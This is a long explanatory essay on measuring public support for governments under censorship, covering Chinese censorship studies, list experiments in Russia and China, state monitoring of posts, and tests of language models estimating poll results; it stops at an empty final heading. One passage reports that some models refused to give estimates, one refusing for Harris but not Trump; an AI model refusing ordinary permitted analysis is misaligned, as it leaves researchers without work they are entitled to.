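Before they studied the Zhanggong emails, King, Pan and Roberts built a system to collect Chinese posts before censors removed them. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), they collected posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011 and checked each post repeatedly to see whether it was still there. This worked because the censors read posts by hand. They made most of their removals within 24 hours, but a program could collect the posts before then. The team chose 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, gathered about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of 127,283. About 13% of posts disappeared.

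How sensitive a topic seemed in advance explained little about how heavily it was censored. Censors removed 24% of posts on the most sensitive topics and 16% on the least sensitive. So the researchers looked for sudden bursts of posting, found 87, and traced each to an event. They classed an event as having "collective action potential" if it involved a protest or crowd, people who had organised one before, or the kind of nationalist feeling that had led to protests in the past. In bursts about such events, the removal rate averaged 27 percentage points higher than at other times for the same topic. In bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

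Whether a post praised or criticised the state made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of both kinds during events with collective action potential, and about 10% of both during other events. For example, they left up a post that called a city government shameless and greedy and said its officials all had mistresses, but removed one that condemned a man who had bombed government buildings in Fuzhou and praised the government's record on compensation for demolished homes. The main exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which the censors removed at high rates all the time.

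Censors who delete praise and criticism of each topic at equal rates can still distort the overall share of supportive posts. Suppose 1,000 people each write one post about a court. Of these, 800 discuss a ruling and split evenly, while 200 discuss a march to shut the court down, and only 10% of those support the court. Overall support is 42%. Censors then delete 10% of the posts about the ruling and 80% of the posts about the march, regardless of opinion. Among the 760 posts that remain, support is 48%, which is a modest error, and most posts are still critical. But posts about the march, most of which plainly reject the court's authority, have fallen from 20% of the total to 5%.

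The complaints that remain may even be a good sign for the state. King and colleagues cite Martin Dimitrov's argument that regimes collapse when people stop bringing them grievances, because this suggests that people no longer regard the state as legitimate. Someone who writes an angry post demanding that a ministry repair a road is treating the ministry as responsible for it, but a stance classifier would count the post as opposition.

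### How far the finding extends

Many Chinese sites hold some posts for review before publication, and researchers who only watch published posts never see the ones that are rejected. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore opened accounts on sites across the country, submitted texts with randomly assigned content and recorded which ones appeared. They also set up their own social media site so they could ask the software company's support staff how to censor it properly. About two-thirds of sites used automatic review, mostly by matching keywords. The automatic review worked badly, and human censors corrected its mistakes afterwards. The experiment supported the earlier finding that censors block posts about collective action but allow criticism of the government, including its top leaders.

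Other researchers think the finding is overstated. Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many of the critical posts in the 2013 study coincided with campaigns in which the state had asked the public to criticise its proposals. Censors may treat uninvited criticism differently. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) cites two later studies in which negative sentiment was the strongest predictor of censorship. *Dilemma of Criticism* presents both the collective-action explanation and Tai's rival explanation, that the Communist Party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy.

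If Tai's explanation is right, it is the worst case for measuring legitimacy, because removal would depend on the belief that the researcher wants to count. The evidence is mixed. King and colleagues quote a blog post that called talk of democracy within the party an excuse for one-party rule and was not removed. But neither that post nor the thousands of critical posts they say they have can show that denials of the party's right to rule survive as often as insults to a city government.

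Censors also miss a great deal. Qin, Stromberg and Wu, in *The Political Economy of Social Media in China*, searched 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. They found over 2.5 million about protests and 382,000 about riots and other conflicts. Most of these posts had probably survived censorship. The company that collected the data would have caught some before deletion, but it visited all but the most-followed accounts no more than once every two days, and an earlier study cited in the paper found that 90% of deletions on Weibo happened within a day. Estimates of the share of posts that censors remove from Weibo are more than a decade old, and they range from 0.01% to 12%, which is too wide to use for correcting data.

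### Posts that nobody writes

A system that collects posts before censors delete them still misses posts that people decided not to write. King and colleagues expected threats, violence and the resulting self-censorship to be the most important things their method left out.

In 2013, China introduced a penalty of up to three years in prison for posting a false and defamatory rumour that other users reposted more than 500 times. PRI (2013) spoke to Zhu Dake, a professor and culture critic in Shanghai with nearly 100,000 followers on Weibo, who described the rules as a noose that would continue to tighten. Zhu still posted, but he took care to start from information in official media and then add a comment. A researcher counting his posts would notice no change, though he now kept to subjects that the official media covered. The penalty also depended on how widely a post spread, so a critic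 with 50 followers had less to fear than one with 100,000. A measure that gives more weight to widely shared posts would therefore depend most on the people with the strongest reason to be careful.

The number of people the law silenced is much harder to estimate. According to Qin and colleagues, the number of microblog users in China fell by about 28 million in 2013, but Weibo was also losing ground to the messaging service WeChat that year. Some users may have left because they were afraid, and others may just have followed their friends to WeChat.

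Arrests don't always reduce the volume of criticism. *Text-as-Data Methods to Study Mass-Media Manipulations in Autocracies* (La Lova, 2025) reviews work by Pan and Siegel on Saudi Arabia, where imprisonment silenced individual critics but led their followers to dissent more online. After such an arrest, the number of critical posts could rise even though the best-known critics have stopped posting. A researcher who follows a fixed panel of prominent accounts would then report the opposite trend from one who counts every post.

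Removing some of users' anonymity had a limited effect on Weibo. *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* (2025) monitored 165 official and media accounts in real time to collect comments before censors acted. It found that critics abroad kept posting after Weibo began to display users' locations, and that quarrels between regions grew worse. But Chinese police can't easily reach people abroad, so the persistence of overseas critics is weak evidence of how critics in China respond.

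People may also keep quiet because they expect other people to be intolerant of their views. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* describes an experiment with video clips about a law, in which participants thought they were more tolerant of the law's opponents than other people were. The researchers suspect that the clips affected people's willingness to give feedback largely by changing these beliefs about others. If people overestimate how intolerant others are, a critical view can be common yet rarely appear in public.

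### Why public opinion can seem to change overnight

The economist Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" to explain how regimes such as the Soviet Union could look stable and then quickly fall. In his theory, people have a private preference and a public one. They choose the public one by weighing the discomfort of lying against the penalty for telling the truth, which depends on how many other people are telling it. People can fear their colleagues' disapproval as well as the state, which is why preference falsification also occurs in democracies.

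In an invented example, ten people privately reject a government. One will criticize it publicly whatever the others do. Two will speak once two others have, and the remaining seven have thresholds that rise one at a time from three others to nine. At first only one person speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two. Then one of the people waiting for two decides that one is enough, and she becomes the second critic. Her post prompts a third person to speak, and each new critic prompts the next until all ten are speaking.

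All ten people rejected the government from the start, and the only thing that changed was one woman's willingness to criticize it publicly. Yet a count of posts would show criticism rising tenfold within days, and a researcher might well mistake this for a collapse of legitimacy.

### List experiments on Putin

Political scientists use list experiments to estimate how much people hide their views. Respondents report only how many items on a list they agree with. *Is Putin's popularity real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) reports several such experiments from early 2015. The Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, showed half of its roughly 1,600 respondents the names of three politicians and asked how many they supported. The other half saw the same three names plus Vladimir Putin. Because the lists were assigned at random, the two halves should support the three politicians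 equally, so the difference in their average counts estimates the share who support Putin. In January the averages were 1.11 and 1.92, which gives an estimate of 81%, compared with 86% who said they supported him when asked directly.

The privacy makes the list figure less precise, because people's views of the other three politicians add noise. The margin of error was about 2 points for the direct figure and about 10 for the list figure. Reducing the list figure's margin to 2 points would take about 25 times as many respondents, or 40,000 people.

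Two biases also distort the estimate in opposite directions. A respondent who supports nobody on the longer list would reveal that she doesn't support Putin by answering "zero", so she may answer "one" instead, which inflates his estimated support. PONARS Eurasia's *Is Putin’s Popularity Real?*, a memo by the same team, calculates that in the most extreme case, where everyone who answered "one" was hiding a zero, Putin's support would have been only 44% to 47%. The team thinks this implausible, since many Russians presumably supported Putin and no one else on the list. The other bias, artificial deflation, is a tendency to undercount when a list is longer, which makes a popular leader look less popular than he is.

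To check for deflation, the researchers also used a list with the former Cuban leader Fidel Castro in place of Putin, alongside other foreign politicians. Russians have no obvious reason to lie about Castro, yet the list put his support 9 points lower than the direct question did. This gap was as large as the gaps for Putin, so the researchers concluded in 2015 that Putin's popularity was mostly real.

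Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues repeated the exercise as repression increased. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (2023) reports much larger gaps, both for Putin and for placebo figures whom nobody needed to lie about. These included the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982, and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had run for president as the Communist Party's candidate.

| Person and date | Direct question (%) | List experiment (%) | Gap (points) |
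|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, June 2021 | 69 | 48 | 21 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Grudinin, June 2021 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Putin, June 2022, list of leaders | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022, list of leaders | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Putin, June 2022, list of statements | 84 | 55 | 29 |
| Castro, June 2022, list of statements | 54 | 23 | 31 |

Without the placebos, these results would suggest that about a fifth of Russians were pretending to support Putin. If deflation affects the estimates for both men equally, subtracting Castro's gap from Putin's gives a rough estimate of how many Russians falsely claimed to support Putin. For June 2022, this is 7 points with the lists of leaders and −2 points with the lists of statements. But each estimate has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no falsification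 to nearly 20 points of it. Frye and colleagues cautiously conclude that Putin was about as popular as the polls suggested.

The results for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fit this judgement. Shortly after his arrest in 2021, 20% to 22% of respondents said directly that they supported him, and the list estimates were 15% to 23%. If fear had distorted the direct answers, the lists should have shown more support, although deflation could have hidden the difference.

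The direct question and the list of historical leaders agreed more closely on changes over time than on levels. Between June 2021 and June 2022, support for Putin rose by 15 points in both. Subtracting one year's figure from another removes any bias that stays the same size.

### List experiments on the Chinese Communist Party

Direct surveys in China find overwhelming support for the government. *Making the List* notes that 94.6% of respondents in the 2018 World Values Survey reported a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) think that much of this reported support comes from fear. They surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. Hickel's *Support for government in China* summarises their results with those of four other teams.

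When asked directly in June, 94% of respondents supported Xi Jinping's leadership and 86% thought China's system of government was best. By the list method, 65% to 70% supported Xi and only a little over half favoured the system. Of those who said directly that they wouldn't join a protest, 8% gave fear of the consequences as the reason. By the list method, nearly 40% of respondents were staying away out of fear. The gap between direct and list answers was larger for the system than for Xi, and the question about the system is the closest of these to a measure of diffuse support.

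The three researchers treat their list estimates as an upper limit on the party's support, because people who suspect online surveillance may not trust a list either. This is reasonable, but artificial deflation would make the same estimates too low, and the article's main text reports no placebo test like the Castro one. The researchers also describe the rate of falsification in China as nearly three times that in Russia, using Russian results from 2015. China no longer stands out much when compared with the Russian gaps from 2020 to 2022, which ranged from 9 to 29 points.

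Deflation can't explain everything in the Chinese results, however, because it lowers list estimates, and the estimate for fear of protesting went up. Careless answers could have both lowered Xi's support and raised the fear figure. Someone who picks a number at random averages 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, so random answers pull any estimate toward 50%. But more than 60% of respondents would have had to answer at random to move Xi's support from 94% to 67%, and the team found much the same results after excluding inattentive people. Some Chinese respondents were almost certainly hiding something, though nobody can say whether it was 10% of them or 30%.

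Results from other list experiments in China vary just as much. According to Hickel, Tang found that trust in the national government was only 4 points lower than in the direct question, while later studies found trust or support of between 62% and 77%. Tang surveyed people face to face and included items that others could verify, such as attending a sports match every week, which may have made respondents doubt that their answers were private.

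### Russia during the war

Support for the invasion of Ukraine is a narrower question than legitimacy, but researchers have studied it closely, and Russians can be punished for expressing opposition. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) surveyed 3,000 people for *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* on 4 April 2022, less than six weeks after the invasion began. They recruited respondents on Toloka, a Russian website that pays people for small online tasks. Asked directly, 68% said they supported the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine. The list experiment put support at 53%. When Chapkovski and Schaub repeated the analysis with different data for *Solid support or secret dissent?*, the gap was about 10 points.

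Both gaps are within the range found for Castro (9 to 31 points), so they are weak evidence on their own. The comparison between groups is better evidence. Among people who generally avoid risks, 66% supported the war when asked directly, but the list method put support at 46%. Among people who like risks, the two methods gave similar results. Deflation should lower the list estimate in both groups, unless cautious people also count list items differently. The estimates are rough, though, because each group is only half of the sample.

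Fear of the police is probably only one reason people overstate their support for the war. In a further experiment, Chapkovski and Schaub found that 87% of people who got most of their news from television supported the war when asked directly, but their support as measured by the list was similar to everyone else's. The researchers think some people were going along with what seemed to be the proper opinion.

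Greene and Robertson, in *Russian Society and the War*, reach a similar view from an online survey of 2,000 Russians in July 2025. Just over a quarter of respondents had strong positive feelings about politics, and about 5% had strong negative ones. The remaining two-thirds showed little emotion and were often dissatisfied, and fewer than half were happy with the Kremlin's handling of the war. Yet this group was as likely as the enthusiasts to justify the regime's hold on power, and cared just as much about agreeing with the majority. Greene and Robertson warn that this consensus could break down quickly if people began to sense that others were changing their minds, as happens with Kuran's ten critics.

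Question wording adds to the uncertainty. Over two years of the war, different pollsters put support for it at between 60% and 75%, according to the Atlantic Council. In surveys from 2023 onwards, a Ukrainian think tank found that 72% to 75% of Russians wanted to end the war "as early as tomorrow", and 81% did in May 2026 (reported in Meduza's *81% of Russians support ending the war ‘as early as tomorrow’*, 2026). If the surveys reached similar people, at least three in ten would give both answers. Both can be sincere, since someone can back the army and want the war to stop. Re:Russia (2025), citing another survey project, reported that by October 2025 fewer Russians felt they had to show solidarity with the front. This change in social pressure could alter what people post before it alters what they think.

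All these experiments measure what people hide from a pollster. A post is visible to employers, relatives and the police, often under the author's name, so people probably hide more in posts than in surveys.

### What researchers can recover from text

An archive of deleted posts can correct for removal. One called Weiboscope repeatedly checked the timelines of selected Weibo accounts and recorded a "permission denied" message when a post had become unavailable. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (2025) used a random 1% of the archive's more than 111 million rows from 2012 to train a program that predicts deletion. With such an archive, a researcher can compare how often supportive and critical posts survive and put the ratio into the identity. In the earlier example of a country where censors removed three in every seven critical posts, this would recover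 the true level of support. The correction works only if the archive records posts before censors remove them, the error message means censorship, and the selected accounts resemble the rest. It can't account for posts that a site held back before publication or that people never wrote.

Researchers can also study sites the censor doesn't control. *Unveiling the Dynamics of Censorship, COVID-19 Regulations, and Protest* (2023) studies r/china_irl, a Chinese-language forum on the American site Reddit. People can discuss protests openly there, but they have chosen to go outside the Chinese internet to do so, and many may have emigrated. Using their posts to infer what people in China would say without censorship assumes that emigrants and people who get around the firewall think like the rest of the population, which is doubtful when the subject is a government that some of them left.

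Comparing platforms is more useful for finding missing subjects than for measuring missing opinions. La Lova suggests comparing state-controlled news with more independent media to find out what a regime wants to hide. If half of an exile forum is discussing a bank protest that no domestic site mentions, something has removed the subject from domestic sites. The proportion of exiles who support the protesters is a much poorer guide to opinion in the city where the protest happened.

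Sudden changes in censorship are also informative, though at best they reveal what officials fear the public thinks. King and colleagues found that what the censors removed sometimes changed before the government acted offline, for example before an arrest. A jump in deletions about a court may mean that officials expect trouble over it. This assumes that the officials are well informed and that they ordered the deletions. Internal Weibo orders from 2011 to 2014, leaked by a former employee, show a company trying to appease the censors without driving its users away (China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News*), so a jump might instead come from a nervous manager.

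### Why rulers need the criticism they punish

Like researchers, rulers without free elections or open media have few ways to learn how much of their support is sincere, and they have more at stake. La Lova, citing Gehlbach and colleagues, writes that the more a ruler represses, the fewer reliable signals of opinion remain, so the ruler must either send in the security forces as a precaution or risk underestimating the opposition.

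Suppose a ruler wants to know whether 30% or 60% of the country rejects him. If 80% of opponents speak freely, then 24% or 48% of the population will be openly critical, and the two cases are easy to tell apart. If fear reduces the share who speak to 5%, the figures fall to 1.5% and 3%. The ruler also doesn't know exactly how frightened people are. Open criticism from 3% of the population could mean that 60% are opposed and 5% of them speak, or that 30% are opposed and 10% of them do, and a larger sample of posts wouldn't show which.

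Online complaints can give an autocrat useful information, which is a reason to tolerate some of them. King and colleagues argue that China's leaders use online criticism to identify local officials who are failing to keep people content, and then replace them. Central leaders can't rely on reports from those officials, who have a strong incentive to hide bad news. If so, it would make sense to censor posts that could help crowds form but leave complaints up, because leaders would keep the information while removing the risk of protest.

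Qin and colleagues tested how informative the posts are, using about 600 large protests, strikes and conflicts and 200 corruption cases against senior figures. Weibo posts predicted the protests, strikes and conflicts a day ahead and corruption charges a year ahead, whereas newspaper coverage predicted neither. As with the election forecasts, the researchers already knew which events had happened. The corruption result is also ambiguous, because online accusations may reveal an official's guilt or may cause the investigation. Either way, the posts helped to find particular problems. That is much easier than learning whether people think the party should rule, since people have a reason to report a corrupt mayor if they expect Beijing to act.

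Chinese agencies built a large industry around monitoring such posts. By 2013, government bodies across the country had invested heavily in software to track online activity and gauge opinion, and an agency of the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published yearly reports on the most discussed events. More recent systems use LLMs. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts that used ChatGPT to work on the code and sales material of a social media monitoring tool. The operators claimed the tool sent Chinese security services real-time reports about protests in Western countries. An LLM can detect sarcasm and coded language better than a keyword list can, so it should miss fewer of the complaints people post, but it can't detect those they keep to themselves.

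### Monitoring in Kazakhstan

Kazakhstan combines elections and other formally democratic institutions with tight executive control. Since 2019, its government has promoted the idea of a "Listening State" that responds to citizens. *Public opinion monitoring technologies* (Smailova, Kuzembayeva and colleagues, 2025) examined how the government uses surveys, text-message polls and sentiment analysis of social media, using data on 72 policy decisions from 2020 to 2024 and 27 expert responses. Traditional polls still dominated, but top officials increasingly used the newer tools for quick feedback. The government tended to act faster when it relied more on sentiment analysis.

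The correlation was strong, but it doesn't show that the tools sped up decisions. An urgent problem such as a COVID-19 outbreak makes a ministry both watch social media closely and act fast, which would produce the same correlation even if nobody read the analysis. A quick decision also may not be the one people wanted. Smailova and colleagues use the term "policy simulation" for governments that appear to respond to the public without changing anything of substance, and they describe the tools as both an administrative improvement and a possible means of political control.

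OMSystem, a program that monitors Kazakh and Russian texts and has tracked arguments about vaccination in two cities, has a reported accuracy of 95% to 99%. But a program can label posts almost perfectly even when the people with the most to complain about post nothing. An official who sees "98% accurate" on a chart of public mood could easily think the figure describes how well the chart reflects the public.

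### A measure that can name the critics

A survey organisation can discard its respondents' names and keep the totals, but a system that reads posts starts with the names. To weight posts by population, Cerina and Duch had an LLM infer each user's state, age, income and vote, and PoSSUM filled in a questionnaire for every person in its sample. A security service could use the same table as a set of files on individuals. A state that can estimate what share of a city's people reject its authority needs no additional technology to list those people, ranked by the confidence of each inference.

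China already has a channel for using such lists, because its social media companies report users to the government. *Who not what* (Gallagher and Miller, 2021) studied how the companies decide whom to report, and found that the content of posts mattered less than commonly thought and that control often focused on who was posting. An ordinary user may get away with a complaint that would bring an influential user to the attention of the police. This may help to explain why so much criticism stays online. It also means that a high survival rate for critical posts doesn't show that people can write them safely.

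Once people know that the state is reading their posts, monitoring begins to change what they post. Suppose 600 of 1,000 citizens accept a government, 400 reject it, and a tenth of each group posts. The ministry's dashboard correctly shows 60% support. The police then question a few of the critics, others hear about it, and half of the 40 people who used to post criticism stop. Support on the dashboard rises to 75%. If 10 of the 20 who stopped start posting praise because it seems safer, it rises to 78%. The minister may conclude that the policy is working and order more of it, even though the increase comes entirely from critics who went silent or posted insincere praise.

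## Asking a language model what the public believes

An official who no longer trusts online posts because critics have gone quiet might instead ask an LLM what share of the public accepts the government's right to rule. The model will usually give a figure. This differs from having a model label posts or fill in questionnaires for real users, because the model's answer replaces data from the public. The value of that answer depends on where the model got its information.

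If the official asks for a percentage, the answer comes from the model's training text, which includes published polls, news reports about them and a lot of political argument. Unless the model can search the web, its answer cannot reflect events after its training ended.

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers that an LLM gives in place of human respondents. A researcher describes a thousand invented people, such as a 45-year-old nurse in a small town, has the model answer as each of them, and counts the answers. Even if the descriptions match the census perfectly, the link between being a nurse and trusting a court comes from the training text, so a sample of a thousand doesn't contain a thousand separate opinions. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) treats simulating respondents and asking for population shares as separate methods.

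The official could also give the model this week's posts or news articles and ask it to summarize what the public thinks. This adds new information, but that information is distorted by who posts, what agencies plant and what censors delete. The model may also fill gaps in the text with what it learned in training, and the summary won't show which parts it filled in.

### Direct estimates against polls

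*Inferring the Public Mind* (2025) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to estimate the results of four recent Pew Research Center polls. Both did better than simple baseline methods, and GPT-4's error was between 4% and 9%. Both leaned towards the views of Democrats and gave too little weight to those of Republicans. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 were about as accurate on three further Pew surveys and showed less of this bias. An error of 4% to 9% is tolerable for many purposes, but a method with that error could easily miss a fall of 7 percentage points in trust in a court, which would be a major event.

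In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) examined whether models follow public opinion over time. They used a public dataset of answers collected almost daily from about a dozen models and search tools during the 2024 US election campaign. Each model had to predict how voters would answer an exit poll question about whether they viewed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump favourably. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected five polls from July to October from an archive.

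All nine configurations with usable answers overstated Harris's favourability. The median estimate was about 60%, 10 to 15 points above the polls, and the estimates from GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were well above 80%. The errors for Trump were smaller, typically 5 to 10 points, and their direction depended on the poll. Part of the gap may arise because the models were predicting the answers of people who would vote in November, while three of the five polls covered all adults. That difference could explain a few points, but not the 30-point gap for GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

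Models that could search the internet changed their answers more often but still overstated Harris's favourability. GPT-4o, by contrast, gave the same figure for Trump throughout the period. Parikh and colleagues suggest that the models had a decade of text about Trump's standing but much less about Harris's. If this explains the error, models may also misjudge public opinion of a court that few people wrote about until last week's ruling.

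Some models refused to answer, and Claude 3 Haiku refused for Harris but not for Trump. The results therefore describe only the models that gave a number, which may be the overconfident ones.

### Why invented people are too typical

Asking a model to answer as individual people usually gives a worse estimate of public opinion than asking it for the whole distribution of answers. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared the two methods on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. It divided people into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either estimated the distribution of answers or answered 20 times as a single member of the group.

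The direct estimate was closer to the real distribution than the simulated individuals' answers were in 77% of the 1,680 combinations. The simulated individuals' answers varied far too little, and their spread fell short of the real spread by ten times as much as the direct estimates' spread exceeded it. *Inferring the Public Mind* also found that direct estimates were more accurate than averages of simulated individuals. The survey results appeared in March 2023, seven months before GPT-4o-mini's training cutoff, so the model may have seen some of them.

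Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans trust a court, and the two groups are the same size. A model that gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their party will show 100% of Democrats and no Republicans trusting it. The simulated national figure is 50%, which matches the real one. But party explains all of the variation in the simulated answers and only 4% of the variation in the real ones. Giving everyone their group's most likely answer makes people within a group too similar and the groups too different, and checking the national total doesn't reveal either error.

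Real models come close to this extreme on some questions. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on two large surveys. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. On the American questions, no model predicted individuals' answers better than a table of the most common answer in each demographic group. On questions from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than this kind of baseline. The more capable models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest one.

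Describing each person in more detail doesn't remove the problem. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built 14,000 simulated respondents, each with the background and values of a real participant in the European Social Survey. It compared the answers Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini gave to 15 questions about attitudes with the real participants' answers. The descriptions explained 19% of the variation in the real answers but around 70% in each model's answers. The models' answers correlated with the real ones at only 0.28 and 0.26, whereas a statistical prediction from the same descriptions, fitted to real answers, reached 0.44. Running the prompt again added little variety.

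The simulated answers also varied along about five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for people's answers. This matters for legitimacy because separating specific from diffuse support depends on people who hold one without the other, such as the voter who hates the rent law ruling but accepts the court. If a model's answers about the ruling determine its answers about the court, a silicon sample will contain too few people like her, even if it gets the court's approval rating right.

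### Questions about trust in institutions

Few of these tests single out trust in courts, police, parliament or government. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) used 42 items from the European Social Survey, including trust in the police, the legal system, politicians and the national parliament. Suchecki and Florès report that when the prompt left out the respondent's country, the simulated country averages were unrelated to the real ones, with a median correlation of −0.03 across the questions. Naming the country raised it to 0.52. In both cases, the model had almost no ability to reproduce individuals' answers. Its answers therefore partly reflected which countries are more trusting, but a researcher could get that information by asking about the countries directly.

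*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave models much more information. For each respondent in a 2024 Taiwanese election survey, three open-weight models received the person's demographics, answers to 28 questions and the overall distribution of answers in the population, then predicted the person's answers to 14 other questions. For trust in the executive and in political parties, they predicted the exact answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 64% for a conventional statistical model trained on other respondents.

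This is a respectable result, and Ku and colleagues think it reflects how closely trust in institutions follows party loyalty in Taiwan. But the predictions of trust in parties varied only 42% to 60% as much as the real answers, even though the models were given the overall distributions. The models were also given the respondents' answers to other questions about trust, so the method still required a survey.

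### Recalling a poll

A model can look accurate because it has memorized a published result. Suppose that trust in a court is 60% in nine quarterly polls and falls to 45% in the tenth, after a scandal. A model that memorized the earlier figure and always answers 60% has an average error of only 1.5 points, but it misses the only change in trust over the period.

Testing models on old surveys can't show whether they recalled the answers or inferred them. A better test uses questions that pollsters asked after the model's training ended. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 250 such questions, from polls that began between 1 October and 6 November 2026, mostly in the United States and Western Europe. It also used 961 older questions from seven survey programmes. It tested 16 models without internet access, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra,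 whereas nearly all the models in the other studies are now out of date.

They express accuracy as the number of randomly chosen people whose answers would give an equally good estimate:

worth in respondents = V / G

V measures how much individual answers vary, and G is the model's average squared error, both summed over the answer options. For a yes-or-no question with a 60/40 split, V is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that is 10 points off is wrong by 0.1 on each option, so G is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, and the model is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents.

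The table gives the results for three models. Its last column treats the worth of Claude Fable 5.2 as a sample size and gives the typical error of a random sample that large on a question that splits 60/40.

| Questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3.8-27B | Typical error for Fable 5.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey (US) | 345 | 56 | 19 | 3 |
| OpinionQA (US) | 79 | 38 | 12 | 6 |
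| European Social Survey | 45 | 36 | 11 | 7 |
| Latinobarómetro (Latin America) | 17 | 17 | 7 | 12 |
| Afrobarometer (Africa) | 17 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| GlobalOpinionQA (many countries) | 13 | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| 250 new polls | 49 | 35 | 11 | 7 |

Claude Fable 5.2's score of 345 on the General Social Survey stands out, but it rests on only 21 questions, and Bang and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised results from this widely cited survey. On the new polls, whose results it can't have seen, the model's estimates were worth 49 respondents. That is the best score of any model in the test, and a good one for a model with no data from the survey, but the typical error is still about 7 points.

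Even on new polls, a model may be helped by remembering earlier results, because pollsters repeat questions. In a set of weekly American polls, the best model was worth 75 respondents on questions that appeared in more than one report and 28 on those that appeared only once. The repeated questions may be easier for other reasons, but a model that has read years of presidential approval ratings has a good starting point for the next one. Questions that pollsters rarely ask, such as whether a government must obey a ruling it disagrees with, have no such record, so an LLM may well fall back on figures for confidence or approval, which are much more common in its training text.

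Some estimates are also much worse than the average. The worst tenth of the older questions accounted for half of Claude Fable 5.2's squared error, and the model gives no reliable sign of which questions those are. Checking against a second model helps little, because when the best model was wrong by more than 5 points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93% of the time. All 16 models together were worth 25 respondents on the older questions, compared with 23 for the best one alone. Simulating a panel of 16 individuals did not consistently improve on asking for the percentages.

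A recent poll is far more useful than a model's estimate. For 44 questions that the weekly polls repeated within five weeks, the earlier result estimated the later one as accurately as a sample of 286 respondents would, while models that weren't given the earlier result matched samples of 18 to 86. When Claude Fable 5.2 was given the earlier result, it changed it by less than a point on average and matched a sample of 390, though most of that accuracy came from the earlier poll. Diffuse support usually changes slowly, so an old poll about a court may be better than a new estimate from a model, at least until something dramatic happens.

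### Where there is little to remember

In the table, the models did worst on the surveys that reach furthest beyond rich Western countries. In Africa and Latin America, even the best model was only as informative as 17 respondents. These results are averages over many subjects, so they don't measure how well a model would estimate trust in a particular court. But they suggest that models are least useful where polls are scarce and an alternative is most needed.

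Models have a similar difficulty with unfamiliar online communities. *MindVote* (Mao, Tao and Wang, 2025) tested how well models predict the results of polls that users had posted on Reddit and the Chinese platform Weibo. The dataset has 3,918 polls, half of them translations of the others. On the main measure of how close predictions came to the real results, guessing an equal share for every option scores 0.70 and resampling the real votes scores 0.97. The best of 15 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 0.89, about 70% of the way from the first score to the second.

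Western models did better on Reddit and Chinese models on Weibo. Translating the polls made much less difference, so the models mainly lacked knowledge of the community rather than the language. Telling the models about the platform, the topic and recent events helped. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned on conventional surveys did worse than the general-purpose versions.

These polls record the votes of people who chose to take part, so even a perfect prediction of the results would not describe a national public. Mao and colleagues also removed polls that an automated filter rated as toxic, partly to exclude very controversial subjects. That makes sense for a public benchmark, but it may have removed some of the disputes about authority that a study of legitimacy would need.

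### Does fresh text correct the estimate?

A model could overcome its outdated knowledge by reading new material, but there is little direct evidence on how well this works. The closest evidence comes from Parikh and colleagues, whose models with internet access did no better. Those models could have found the polls, but they still overstated Harris's favourability. However, models and search tools have improved a great deal since 2024.

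Bang and colleagues' results suggest that recent information helps only if it is close to the question. On one set of weekly polls, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 respondents with no real answers in the prompt. Adding about 29 results from other pollsters in the same week raised this to only 31, but adding results for other questions in the same survey raised it to 54. The same-survey results may have provided information about what the public thought that week. They may also have reflected peculiarities of that survey's sample and methods, which would help the model predict the survey more than it would help it estimate public opinion.

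A researcher who wants a model to summarise posts about a court can test whether it uses the posts. She could prepare two collections of 300 posts on the same events, one with 70% critical posts and one with 30%, and ask the model to estimate public support from each. If both estimates are close to the last published poll, the model is mostly relying on its training data. If they are close to 30% and 70% respectively, it is counting posts without accounting for who wrote them.

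### How state media gets into a model's answers

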